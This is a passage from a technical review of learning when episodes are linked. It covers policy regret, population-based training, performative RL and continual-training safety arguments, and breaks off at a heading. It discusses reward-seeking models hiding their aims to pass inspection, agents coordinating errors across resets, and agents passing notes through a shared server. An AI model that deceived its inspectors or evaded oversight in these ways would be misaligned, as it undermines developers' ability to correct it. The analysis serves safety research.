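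A more general result suggests why Q-learning does not settle on cooperation in the cooperation test. According to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that if rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy, agents that learn the values of actions can converge only to a ratifiable policy, meaning one that still looks best to an agent that knows it is following it. Cooperation is not ratifiable in the cooperation test, since an agent that always prefers to cooperate will measure a higher value for defection. The test's state depends on the last action and not directly on the policy, so the result does not strictly apply, but the test behaves like such an environment when a policy stays in place for a long time. Q-learning may therefore keep returning to cooperation, as it did in ten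 of the runs, but it should not stay there, so a designer who wants high long-run reward can't rely on it either.

### A simulated news recommender

The cooperation test has two actions and one parameter. To see whether its results hold in a less artificial setting, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrives, the recommender puts one article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict the click.

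In the simulation, the recommender's choice of top article has lasting effects on users. They become more interested in that type of article, and more or less loyal to the site depending on how much the article interests them. Loyal types of user visit more often. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning about its users, by changing their tastes, or by ending up with users who are easy to predict.

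Twenty recommenders were trained in parallel, each with its own copy of the readership. In half of the trials, population-based training (PBT) replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. With PBT, accuracy rose faster, but who used the site and what they liked also changed faster, and users' interests changed more in total. PBT did not tune any settings, so the copying alone accounts for these differences. After a few hundred steps, the readership typically consisted of a single type of user.

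Any recommender changes its users in this simulation, so faster change with PBT might reflect only faster learning, not an incentive that PBT revealed. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy is more informative. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with PBT had changed their users more than those trained without it, which suggests that more of their accuracy came from the changes. Below 60%, they had changed their users less. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly capable learners pick up on the incentive.

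The pattern held across different settings, as long as the types of user were about equally common at first and loyalty changed faster than interests. But the researchers call the simulation extremely crude, and they built the effects on users into it. The simulation shows that a common way of speeding up training can increase such effects, but not how large they are on a real news site.

### Checkpoints, settings and researchers' choices

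Few developers use PBT on their largest models, but nearly all select among the results of training. They save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, and release the best one. They also try several learning rates and keep the one that works. Each of these choices is an outer loop, so here too it matters whether the candidate helped create the conditions under which it was scored.

Whether checkpoint selection favours influence on later episodes depends on how developers evaluate the checkpoints. If they score every checkpoint on single episodes that begin from a standard reset, no checkpoint can benefit from its earlier behaviour, and selection in the cooperation test would favour defection. If they choose the checkpoint with the highest recent training reward, each checkpoint benefits from the starting conditions it created, and selection favours cooperation. Evaluating checkpoints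 on many consecutive episodes without a full reset has the same effect.

Slow effects complicate selection by training reward. If rough handling wears down a gripper over thousands of episodes, a gentle checkpoint that follows a long rough period will get a low training reward because earlier policies damaged the gripper. Selecting on that reward may then favour whichever policy came before the damage.

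A search over settings works less directly, because it chooses only how the inner loop updates the parameters, but it can still have a large effect. Suppose developers train REINFORCE on the cooperation test for 270 episodes and compare two learning rates by the final reward. On average, a learner that starts at p = 1/2 finishes with a reward of about −0.45 at a learning rate of 0.1, and about −0.29 at 0.01. The search picks 0.01 because the slower learner has moved less far towards defection. If the developers also search over γ, and their code mistakenly carries value estimates across the episode boundary, values of γ above 1/2 will lead to cooperation and higher reward. The search will then select values that activate the bug, and the developers will think the tuning has succeeded.

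Researchers can add another outer loop of selection when they try out algorithms, drop the ones that give poor results and publish the rest, which is sometimes called "grad student descent". Carlsmith accepts that this could in principle select for longer-term optimisation. But he expects such outer pressures to be weak enough, compared with gradient descent, that he ignores them when estimating how likely models are to acquire dangerous long-term goals. More generally, he says that an outer loop may exert much less pressure than the updates inside it, depending on the details.

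Choosing the best of 1,000 models conveys at most about 10 bits of information, because 10 bits are enough to distinguish 1,000 options. Choosing among 20 checkpoints conveys fewer than 5. By contrast, a training run may make many thousands of updates, each adjusting every parameter. If those updates consistently punish a behaviour, choosing a model at the end is unlikely to bring it back unless some of the candidates still have it.

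The argument is weaker when the outer loop runs often, as in PBT with a short interval. It is also weaker when the inner loop pushes neither way, as when plain policy gradients train an agent that can leave a useful note without losing any reward. Even weak selection by the outer loop could then determine whether note-leaving spreads, especially if developers build each new model from the last one they selected.

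Developers' inspections may also favour models that seek reward beyond the current episode. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode*, a 2026 essay, considers models whose goal is reward itself. It argues that training on linked episodes works against a model that seeks reward beyond the current episode, because helping another episode takes time or reward away from this one. However, such a model has a reason to hide its aims, since it gains from being released. A model that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from release and may fail an inspection that the other passes. Developers who keep retraining until a model passes could therefore select for models that look further ahead.

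The essay judges the pressures towards caring about later episodes to be weaker overall. Among models that seek reward, it tentatively gives a 55% chance to those that care only about the current episode, 25% to those that also care about later episodes and protect that aim during training, and 20% to those that care about later episodes but don't protect that aim. These are one author's estimates. The argument about training also assumes an algorithm that penalises a policy for helping later episodes and never rewards it for doing so. Plain policy gradients fit that description, but population-based training with separate environments does not, and Q-learning fits it only some of the time.

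## What online-learning guarantees cover

Online learning theory seems well suited to linked episodes. In every round a learner chooses an action and receives a reward, and the theory makes no assumption about how the rewards arise, so they don't have to be independent or come from a fixed distribution. Theorists usually imagine that an adversary who knows the learning algorithm sets them. Even so, many algorithms guarantee that, for every possible sequence of rewards, the average gap between the learner's reward and a benchmark shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A designer might hope to treat each episode as one round and rely on such a guarantee without checking whether the episodes affect each other.

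The guarantee still holds when episodes are linked, but its benchmark may no longer be worth matching. The benchmark is usually the best fixed action under the conditions the learner actually met, including those it created. All numerical examples below are original calculations.

### Regret and policy regret

Let rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t if the learner has taken the actions a₁ to aₜ. Because the reward can depend on the whole history, the adversary can react to anything the learner has done. Over T rounds, the learner's regret is

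Regret = max over a of E[ Σₜ ( rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, a) − rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, aₜ) ) ].

In every round, this formula replaces the learner's action with a but leaves the history as it was. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that this describes a situation that could never occur. The adversary would have to react to the learner's real actions while the learner secretly played a instead. They propose a different measure:

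Policy regret = max over a of Σₜ rₜ(a, …, a) − E[ Σₜ rₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ].

Policy regret compares the learner's total with what it would have earned by playing a from the start, with the adversary reacting to that.

How much the two measures can differ depends on the adversary's memory. An oblivious adversary, such as the weather, ignores past actions, so the reward depends only on the round and the current action, and the measures are equal. An adversary with memory m can also react to the previous m actions. The cooperation test and the part-sorting robot both have m = 1, because the reward depends on the current action and the one before it. An adversary with unbounded memory can react to any earlier action. For example, a note left on a server and never deleted could affect the reward in any later round.

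A learner has "no regret" if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. For example, if regret grows as √T, it is about 1,000 after a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

### The two measures in the cooperation test

Defecting in the cooperation test always earns 1/2 more than cooperating would have in the same round, so a learner that always defects has zero regret. But if it had cooperated from the start, it would have earned 1/2 less in the first round and 1/2 more in each later round. Its policy regret over T rounds is therefore (T − 1)/2 − 1/2 = T/2 − 1.

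| | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 0 | T/2 − 1 |
| **Always cooperate** | T/2 | 0 |

No learner can keep both regret and policy regret small, because the two always add up to about T/2. If it cooperates in n of the T rounds, its regret is n/2 and its policy regret is (T − n)/2, give or take 1. To keep regret low, the learner must defect in almost every round, as a designer who wants confinement would hope. To keep policy regret low, it must cooperate in almost every round, which earns the most in the long run. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that in some environments, every sequence of actions that does well by one measure does badly by the other.

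In the test, low regret guarantees confinement only because cooperating lowers the reward in the current round. In the baseline version with β = 0, cooperating does not lower that reward, so every sequence of actions has zero regret. A no-regret guarantee then does not establish whether the learner acts for the sake of later rounds.

A learner can even achieve low regret by doing damage. Arora and colleagues imagine an adversary that always responds to one particular action by making every action in the next round as bad as possible. A learner that keeps repeating this action does terribly, but its regret stays almost constant, because in each round any other action would have done just as badly. They say such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". A robot that broke its gripper in the first episode and earned nothing afterwards would likewise have almost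 no regret.

### When one action decides everything

Policy regret avoids this problem, but no algorithm can keep it low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this using only one decisive action. For any learner, let y be its most likely first-round action and p the probability of choosing it. With two actions, p is at least 1/2.

Now suppose the first round gives no reward. In every later round, all actions earn 0 if the learner's first action was y, and 1 otherwise. The learner's expected total is (1 − p)(T − 1). Always playing an action other than y would have earned T − 1, so the policy regret is at least p(T − 1), which is at least about 500,000 with two actions and a million rounds. Nothing the learner does after the first round can reduce it. The learner's ordinary regret is zero, because in each round all actions earn the same.

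The adversary in this proof is designed to defeat one particular learner, and a real environment may be less adversarial. But a designer cannot establish this from the learning algorithm alone. Any guarantee about long-run reward needs some assumption about how past actions affect the environment.

The adversary can also keep adapting after the first round. In another example from Arora and colleagues, it runs a copy of EXP3, a standard algorithm that assigns a probability to each action and adjusts these probabilities after every reward. If the adversary penalises each action by its current probability, EXP3 ends up choosing uniformly at random and loses a fixed amount per round. Repeating any single action would have led to almost no loss per round in the long run. A rival pricing program that could predict its opponent's choices might have a similar effect.

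### Repeating each action for a block of rounds

If the adversary's memory is bounded, a simple change makes low policy regret possible. Arora and colleagues start with an ordinary bandit algorithm, which sees only the reward of the action taken, and group the rounds into blocks of length τ. The algorithm chooses an action at the start of each block, and the learner repeats it until the block ends. The algorithm then receives the block's average reward and updates once, as if a single round had passed.

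The method relies on the condition that τ is greater than m. The adversary can still react to the previous block during the first m rounds of the new one. After that, it remembers only the current action, so the rewards are the same as if the learner had always played it. Let R(J) be a bound on the original algorithm's regret over J rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1. The policy regret is then at most

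τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the algorithm's ordinary regret over T/τ blocks, multiplied by the block length, τ. The second term accounts for m spoilt rounds in each block, and the third accounts for rounds left over at the end. The theorem gives no bound if τ is m or less.

For bandit algorithms such as EXP3, R(J) grows as √J, so the first term grows as √(τT). Longer blocks increase this term but reduce the second. A block length proportional to T^(1/3) balances the two best, and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). Average policy regret shrinks at the same rate as the error in a switchback experiment without burn-in, so cutting it to a tenth takes a thousand times as many rounds. In 2012 it was unclear whether a better method existed. The 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues cites a later proof that no bandit algorithm can improve on this rate in general, even when past actions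 affect the learner's losses only through a penalty for switching.

For a million rounds of the cooperation test, the recommended block length for EXP3 is about 47. With that block length, the bound on policy regret is about 0.06 per round, compared with almost 0.5 for a learner that always defects.

The bound is much weaker when effects last longer. Suppose a gripper's condition depends on how the robot handled parts over the past 1,000 episodes (m = 1,000). With the standard block length, which does not depend on m, it takes about ten billion episodes for the bound to improve on the trivial one, that the learner can't lose more than the full reward in every episode. If the designer knows m and chooses the block length accordingly, this falls to about 75,000 episodes.

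In the cooperation test, the block method works for the same reason as an outer loop that scores learners on a block of rounds. Over a block of τ rounds, always cooperating earns τ/2 − 1 more than always defecting, so cooperation scores higher once τ exceeds 2. The method earns more in the long run because it makes the learner respond to rewards in later rounds. In Carlsmith's terms, it extends the incentivized episode from one round to a block. A designer who wants confinement should not use it, even though its formal guarantee is stronger than that of the algorithm it modifies.

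This effect requires the learner to repeat the same action, not just keep the same policy. If a policy chooses at random in each round whether to cooperate, with even odds, each action is independent of the last. If the algorithm also credits each action only with the reward from its own round, holding that policy fixed for 47 rounds does not favour cooperation.

### Start states in episodic bounds

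Theorists also prove regret bounds for reinforcement learning with whole episodes. Let sₖ be the start state of episode k, πₖ the learner's policy in that episode, and V*(s) the highest expected return that any policy could earn in one episode from state s. A common definition of regret over K episodes is

Σₖ [ V*(sₖ) − V_πₖ(sₖ) ].

Many of these bounds allow an adversary to choose each start state after seeing everything that has happened so far. They therefore cover a robot whose own behaviour determines how the next episode begins, as long as the dynamics and rewards stay the same from one episode to the next. But both terms in the formula use the start state that the learner actually met, so the bounds compare the learner with the best policy from those states, not with a policy that would have led to better ones.

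The part-sorting robot can meet its theoretical regret bound and still earn far less than it could. Rough handling earns 1 point more than gentle handling from either kind of tray, so a robot that is always rough has zero regret. Yet a robot that is always gentle earns about 3,000 points more over 1,000 episodes.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) criticize regret measures that evaluate a reference policy only on the states the agent reached. In their example, an agent chooses between two unknown actions. One leads to "Heaven", where rewards are high forever, and the other to "Hell", where they are low forever. Such a measure counts an agent that enters Hell as successful from then on, because every action there is equally bad.

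Adding the tray to the state doesn't solve the problem, because sₖ already includes it. The designer has to change the formula so that the reference policy produces its own sequence of start states. The comparison then measures long-run reward and has the same difficulties as policy regret.

### Opponents that react

The same gap appears when the learner plays against another agent. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) defines regret for games with several steps and changing states by comparing the learner with the best fixed policy against the sequence of policies the opponent actually used. If a rival pricing program started a price war in response to the learner's first discount, the fixed policy would be evaluated against the same price war, even if it never offered a discount.

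*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) uses policy regret instead. In each episode, the opponent chooses a policy after seeing the learner's current policy and some or all of its earlier ones. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that limiting the opponent's memory is not enough to make learning practical.

| Opponent | What a learner can achieve |
|---|---|
| Remembers every earlier policy | Policy regret can grow in proportion to T |
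| Has limited memory, but its way of responding changes over time | Learning can take a number of episodes that grows exponentially with episode length |
| Has limited memory and a fixed way of responding | The learner may have to try almost every policy |
| Also responds similarly to similar policies | Policy regret can grow as slowly as √T |

Even small problems have too many policies to try them all. With 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, there are 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, or about a quadrillion. If an opponent cooperated with only one of them, the learner would find this very hard to discover. But if the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, the learner can generalise from the ones it has tried.

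*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T result to learners that cannot see the whole state, such as a self-driving car among human drivers who adapt to it. The algorithm keeps one policy for a long stretch of episodes, called an epoch, and the maximum length doubles from one epoch to the next. It ends an epoch early if the data do not fit the model behind its policy. Because the policy changes rarely, an opponent with memory m adds only a term proportional to m log T to the policy regret. Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √T growth, even against an opponent with no memory.

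These results guarantee high long-run reward, but only where one episode affects the next through the opponent. In the 2024 paper every episode begins from the same state, and in the 2026 paper the start state comes from a fixed distribution, so neither covers changes that persist between episodes, such as a tray that stays scattered or a file left on a disk. The results also assume that the opponent reacts smoothly. An agent that behaves normally until it finds a particular note, and then changes its behaviour completely, would violate that assumption.

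Other researchers let the comparison strategy respond to what the opponent does. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this matters with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If both players minimise ordinary regret, their average play converges to mutual defection, which earns each player 0.2 per round in the paper's version of the game. If both play tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last action, each earns 0.6. Tit-for-tat has linear ordinary regret because defecting would have earned more in each round. It does not have linear regret under Repeated Policy Regret, the measure the paper proposes.

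They also find that bounded memory can be too weak an assumption in such games. Consider an opponent that cooperates only if both players cooperated in the previous round. It remembers only one round, but if the learner defects once, it will defect forever, because each round it sees its own previous defection. Its actions carry forward the information about the first defection. Agents that read only the latest note on a server could similarly preserve a message by copying it into each new note. The 2012 theorem avoids this problem because its memory limit applies to the rewards, which can depend only on the learner's last few actions.

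Liu and colleagues therefore require the influence of older events on both the opponents and the comparison strategy to fade exponentially. They also prove that the comparison strategy must not change too quickly. Even then, the calculations are difficult. One of their algorithms assumes a tool that can solve hard optimisation problems, another compares the player only with strategies that deviate in one round at a time, and a third requires opponents that change slowly.

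*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) limits how strongly the adversary reacts instead of the length of its memory. Over T rounds, the total effect of past actions may grow only as √T, which is roughly 1,000 for a million rounds. The cooperation test far exceeds this limit because each action changes the next reward by 1.

All of these guarantees depend on how the opponent would react to a different strategy, so low policy regret does not always mean cooperation. Arora and colleagues (2018) show that two players can both have low ordinary regret and low policy regret if their algorithms are stable, as EXP3 is, meaning that recent events change their behaviour only slightly. The two measures then don't conflict, because neither player reacts much to what the other has just done. Two such players can settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and satisfy both guarantees.

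### Whether continual training limits the damage

Online learning also underlies an argument about AI safety. If developers keep training a system while people use it, each mistake will lead to a correction, so perhaps the system can make only a limited number of bad decisions. The main statement of this argument is Paul Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). It calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that what matters is average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. An unfamiliar situation may then cause bad decisions for a while, but they do little harm in total.

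His formal version judges each decision by all its consequences. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at time t and then behaves as an aligned system would, meaning one that acts as people intend. Let ρ be the most a single output can change this total, and k the delay before the system has trained on recent data. The goal is for total utility over T decisions to fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a million decisions, the allowed gap is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, ignoring the constant.

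To see why regret bounds might deliver this, we can start with a run in which every decision is aligned and replace the decisions, one at a time from first to last, with those the system actually made. Each replacement changes the total by the difference between Uₜ for the aligned output and Uₜ for the actual one. The overall gap is the sum of these differences, and an online-learning algorithm that trains on Uₜ keeps that sum small.

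This argument accounts for influence on later episodes, because Uₜ includes it. For the part-sorting robot, one rough episode gains 1 point now and loses 4 in the next episode, so its value is −3. Training on that value would make the robot gentle, whereas training on each episode's own return makes it rough and still gives zero ordinary regret. A developer who retrains continually on per-episode reward therefore can't rely on Christiano's conclusion. His argument also doesn't provide confinement, since a reward based on Uₜ favours actions whose effects on later episodes the developer has judged worth rewarding.

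Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute Uₜ exactly, since the right decision may depend on facts that take years to emerge. He settles for doing as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what people know at the time. He also notes that the standard √T bound for gradient descent applies to convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, and that training a neural network isn't one. He argues that if gradient descent fails to find the best model, this should hold back aligned and unaligned models alike. He expects a similar bound to hold relative to the best model that training can find, but he doesn't prove it.

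The bound ρk√T is useful only if ρ is small enough. In the impossibility proof, the first action decides the rewards of all later rounds, so ρ is about T and the bound is far larger than the total reward at stake. Christiano excludes such cases by assuming, for example, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. If they could, retraining would come too late or not at all.

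In his view, a low-stakes situation can still be unsafe. Even if AI systems can only change the world in small steps, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. Continual training would not help, because the people or programs assigning the rewards would not recognise the harm. Wear on a gripper is a small example, since each rough episode does so little damage that a supervisor could easily leave it out of the reward.

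Further training can also reinforce a problem, as OpenAI found when its agents improvised a way to communicate through notes on a shared server. Christiano's argument does not cover that case, because there is no sign that the rewards reflected each note's effects on later episodes.

One commenter on the post welcomed the low-stakes assumption because it set aside traps (small sets of actions with irreversible results). The commenter later concluded that existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, and noted that many accounts of AI risk now focus on abrupt, irreversible changes. If that is right, the argument covers the part of the problem people worry about least.

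### A safety case that relies on resets

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how a developer might use the argument. In its example, an AI agent does research in a data centre with no outside connection. The agent might work on a question for 12 hours and then send back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre. They train the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides who wins. They continue this training while the agent is in use, to keep its error rate below some limit ε.

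The developers must then show that errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the errors are as harmful as possible and may be part of a coordinated plan. They list regular resets as one reason to consider the setting low-stakes, because a reset limits how many coordinated actions the agent can take.

Whether a low error rate prevents serious harm can depend on the reset between runs. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 decisions in each run, at most 0.1% of them are bad, and it would take 50 coordinated bad decisions to cause serious harm. One run contains at most 10 bad decisions, so it is safe. But if the agent can continue in one run what it began in another, it could cause serious harm in five runs while staying within the error rate that continual training guarantees.

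Resetting the data centre also leaves some links between runs. Developers read the agent's papers and may act on them, and the agent's parameters carry over from one run to the next. One proposed safeguard is to hold further debates about each finished paper, with developers using the paper only if it passes every time. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate might miss errors that are harmless individually but harmful in total. They also say that the argument from continual training fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm. In those settings, developers would need evidence that the system was not behaving well during training just to avoid being changed. The institute's researchers do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines.

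### Mistakes that nobody can undo

If some mistakes are permanent, an agent cannot safely begin learning by trial and error. In the Heaven or Hell example, an untried action might lead to either place, so both trying it and avoiding it could be serious mistakes. Plaut and colleagues point out that most theoretical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can always recover. They may assume that the environment resets periodically, or that every state remains reachable from every other. Resets that leave something behind weaken the first assumption, and a permanent note on an outside website violates both.

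One solution is to let the agent ask a mentor, such as a surgeon who supervises a surgical robot. The agent measures how similar its current situation is to those it has already received advice about. If the situation is unfamiliar, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Otherwise it acts on its own. The method assumes that advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one.

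Under this assumption and some standard ones, Plaut and colleagues prove that the average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. The agent starts once and never resets. The agent and the mentor each follow their own path through the environment, unlike in the episodic bounds that use the learner's own start states. So an agent that enters Hell when its mentor would have reached Heaven does not count as a success.

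However, the bound on the number of questions can be very large. It grows as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions if n is 1 and more than 500,000 if n is 10. Describing the state of a shared server would take far more than ten dimensions.

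Earlier work suggests that some limit of this kind is unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that in general an algorithm must either ask the mentor constantly or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. It can do better only if how the mentor acts is simple enough to learn.

The guarantee compares the agent only with the mentor, so the mentor's judgement matters too. If the mentor handles parts roughly to save time, an agent that matches the mentor's reward may scatter the tray as often as the mentor does.

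## Retraining in an environment that responds to the policy

Many systems learn in cycles. A news site, for example, might deploy a policy for choosing headlines, collect a day of clicks, train a new policy on them overnight and deploy it the next morning. The readers who produced those clicks were reacting to the old policy, and they will react again to the new one. After enough cycles, retraining may return the policy already in use. That policy is the best one for the environment it has created, but another policy might have performed better in the environment it would have created.

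*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) models this cycle formally. When the learner deploys a policy π, the reward function becomes r_π and the transition probabilities become P_π. The learner collects episodes under these conditions and then trains again. The same policy always produces the same conditions, so this environment is more predictable than the adversaries of online learning theory.

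The model keeps the distribution of start states fixed, but it can still represent links through the start state if the designer adds an opening step to each episode that draws the conditions the policy will face from P_π. All figures below for the cooperation test and an invented news site are original calculations.

### Stable and optimal policies

Let V(π, π′) be the expected return of policy π in the environment that π′ produces. A policy is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π, π), its expected return once the environment has responded to it. A policy π_S is performatively stable if it maximises V(π, π_S) over all policies π, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected return in the environment π_S produces.

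In the cooperation test, always defecting is the only stable policy, because defecting earns more in the current round whatever starting states the deployed policy has produced. But always cooperating is optimal, because it earns the most on average when each policy is evaluated on the starting states it produces.

Suppose the developers start with a policy that always cooperates and earns 0. In the environment it creates, defecting would earn 1/2, so retraining produces a policy that always defects. That policy earns −1/2, because rounds now begin in the bad state. Cooperating would now earn −1, so the process has converged after one cycle to the policy with the lowest long-run average reward. Like REINFORCE, this retraining does not account for the policy's effect on starting conditions.

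Mandal and colleagues show that stable and optimal policies can differ even with one state and two actions, although in their example the optimal policy earns less than 7% more than the stable one. The definition of stability excludes any benefit from a policy improving its environment, which suits the aim of confinement, while optimality includes all of that benefit, which suits the aim of high long-run reward.

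On the news site, the best action depends on how the environment has responded. Let x be the share of headlines that are sensational. Readers tire of these, and their fatigue, w, equals x once they have adjusted. A sober headline always earns 2 points and a sensational one earns 3 − 3w. Sensational headlines earn more until fatigue reaches 1/3, so the policy is stable when x is 1/3. Once readers have adjusted, the average score per headline is 2 + x − 3x², which is highest when x is 1/6.

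| Policy | Share of sensational headlines | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| **Always sober** | 0% | 2.00 |
| **Optimal** | 17% | 2.08 |
| **Stable** | 33% | 2.00 |
| **Always sensational** | 100% | 0.00 |

### Making retraining settle

Retraining may never reach the stable policy. If the site prints only sober headlines, its readers are fresh, and retraining produces a policy that prints only sensational ones. The readers then tire of these, and the next retraining brings back the sober policy. The two policies alternate forever, and the site averages 1 point.

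Mandal and colleagues prevent such swings by adding a penalty. Their algorithm describes a policy by its occupancy measure d(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. Each cycle has three steps.

1. The learner deploys its current policy, and the environment responds with rewards r_t and transitions P_t.
2. Among the occupancy measures that are possible under P_t, the learner finds the one that maximises Σ d(s, a) r_t(s, a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s, a)².
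3. It turns this d into a policy by choosing each action in proportion to d(s, a), and deploys that policy in the next cycle.

The penalty is smallest when the policy spreads its visits evenly, so a change in the rewards shifts the policy partway instead of flipping it. On the news site, retraining from a share x of sensational headlines now leads to a share of 1/2 + (1 − 3x)/(2λ), limited to the range from 0 to 1. Retraining settles if λ is above 1.5. With λ = 2, it settles at 43% sensational headlines and earns 1.88 points, less than the stable policy earns without a penalty.

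To prove convergence in general, Mandal and colleagues assume that small changes in behaviour cause only small changes in the environment:

‖r_d − r_d′‖ ≤ ε_r ‖d − d′‖ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖ ≤ ε_p ‖d − d′‖.

A rival that starts a price war after any discount, however small, would violate these sensitivity conditions. If they hold, a stable occupancy measure exists. Retraining also converges to one for the penalised objective, provided that

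λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴,

where S is the number of states. Convergence is then fast. With γ = 0.9 and λ at twice the minimum, about 30 retrainings bring the occupancy measure within 0.01 of the stable one.

However, the theorem can require a very large penalty. For the news site, it requires a λ of about 51, although 1.5 is enough. With ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and an ε_r of only 0.01, it requires about 76,000. If rewards are at most 1, no policy can earn more than 10 in that problem, so the penalty far outweighs the reward and the policy acts almost at random.

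Mandal and colleagues also bound how far the result can fall short of the optimal policy when the designer chooses λ well. The bound shrinks slowly to zero as the environment becomes less responsive. With ten states, four actions and γ = 0.9, and ignoring constant factors, the bound is smaller than the highest possible return only if the sensitivities are below about five in a billion. Mandal and colleagues expect that a more careful analysis could improve the bound.

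Two variants are closer to practice. In one, the learner takes a single gradient step per cycle instead of solving the whole problem, and it still converges if the step is small and the transitions respond only weakly to the policy. In the other, the learner has only the samples collected by its deployed policy. That policy must visit the situations that the best policy for the new environment would often visit. The number of samples per cycle grows as 1/δ⁴, where δ is the permitted error, so halving the error requires 16 times as many samples.

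### The grid-world experiments

Mandal and colleagues tested these methods in a simulation where a learner steers a character across a grid to a goal. Entering most cells carries a penalty of 0.01 or 0.02, but a few carry a penalty of 0.5. The simulation also has a group of followers, each with a slightly different map of the penalties. Each follower can intervene by taking a penalty of 0.05, and a majority can override the learner's choice of direction. The followers adjust to every new policy, so the learner's environment changes in response to its policy.

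A parameter β controls how abruptly the followers change their behaviour. With λ = 1, retraining settled when the followers responded smoothly but not when they responded abruptly (β = 200). With β held at 10, it settled only if λ was large enough, and larger values made it settle sooner. The gradient version converged with step sizes up to roughly 1/λ and diverged with much larger ones. When the learner relied on sampled episodes, more samples brought it closer to the stable policy.

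These results support the general pattern in the theory and suggest that its numerical conditions are much stricter than necessary. But the experiments measured only how far the policy moved between retrainings and how close it came to the best policy for the current environment, so they are not evidence that the policies retraining settled on earned much reward compared with the optimal policies.

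### Environments that change gradually

Suppose readers tire gradually, with their fatigue moving 1% of the way each day towards the level that the deployed policy would eventually produce. If the site starts with fresh readers and only sensational headlines, fatigue takes 41 days to pass 1/3, so every retraining in the first 40 days returns the same policy. The developers might well conclude that the policy is stable, even though readers are still reacting to it.

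Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) model this in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* by letting each round's rewards and transitions depend on both the deployed policy and the previous round's rewards and transitions. They assume that ε, which measures the influence of the past, is below 1. Under this assumption, if the learner keeps the same policy, the environment approaches a limit that does not depend on where it started. A policy is stable if it is the best one in its own limiting environment. The sensational policy was never stable by this standard. The model does not cover permanent changes, such as irreversible wear to a gripper, because their influence does not fade.

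Retraining every round still converges under these assumptions if the penalty is large enough. The required penalty grows roughly as 1/(1 − ε), so it is about ten times as large for an environment with ε = 0.99 as for one with ε = 0.9. Rank and colleagues compare this with delayed retraining, which keeps each policy in place for several rounds before training the next. The delay reduces the number of retrainings, and it also reduces the required penalty if the environment responds weakly to the policy.

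Their own method, mixed delayed repeated retraining, also combines the data from all the rounds in which a policy was in place. This helps most when the environment changes slowly, because the earlier rounds then resemble the latest one. According to their bounds, if ε is 0.9 and each policy stays for ten rounds, combining the data can reduce the samples needed per round by about 85%. If ε is 0.1, the reduction is at most 10%. In their simulations, the mixed method converged faster and found better solutions than the other two methods.

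### Problems with very many states

The penalty in the original theorem grows with the number of states, which makes the theorem useless for a site with millions of possible reader histories. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) gives conditions for convergence that depend on the number of features, D, instead of the number of states. A feature is a known numerical description of a state and action, such as a reader's age or the length of an article. In a linear Markov decision process, rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features. The policy changes the weights but not the features.

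This requires further assumptions. If two ways of behaving had the same average features, the new penalty would be the same for both, and retraining might settle on the wrong one. Mandal and Radanović therefore assume that different occupancy measures always differ enough in their features. They also assume that the sensitivity of the transitions stays below a fixed limit, whereas in the original theorem a large enough λ can make up for any sensitivity. The designer must supply the features in advance, so the result does not cover a neural network that learns its own.

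### Searching for the optimal policy

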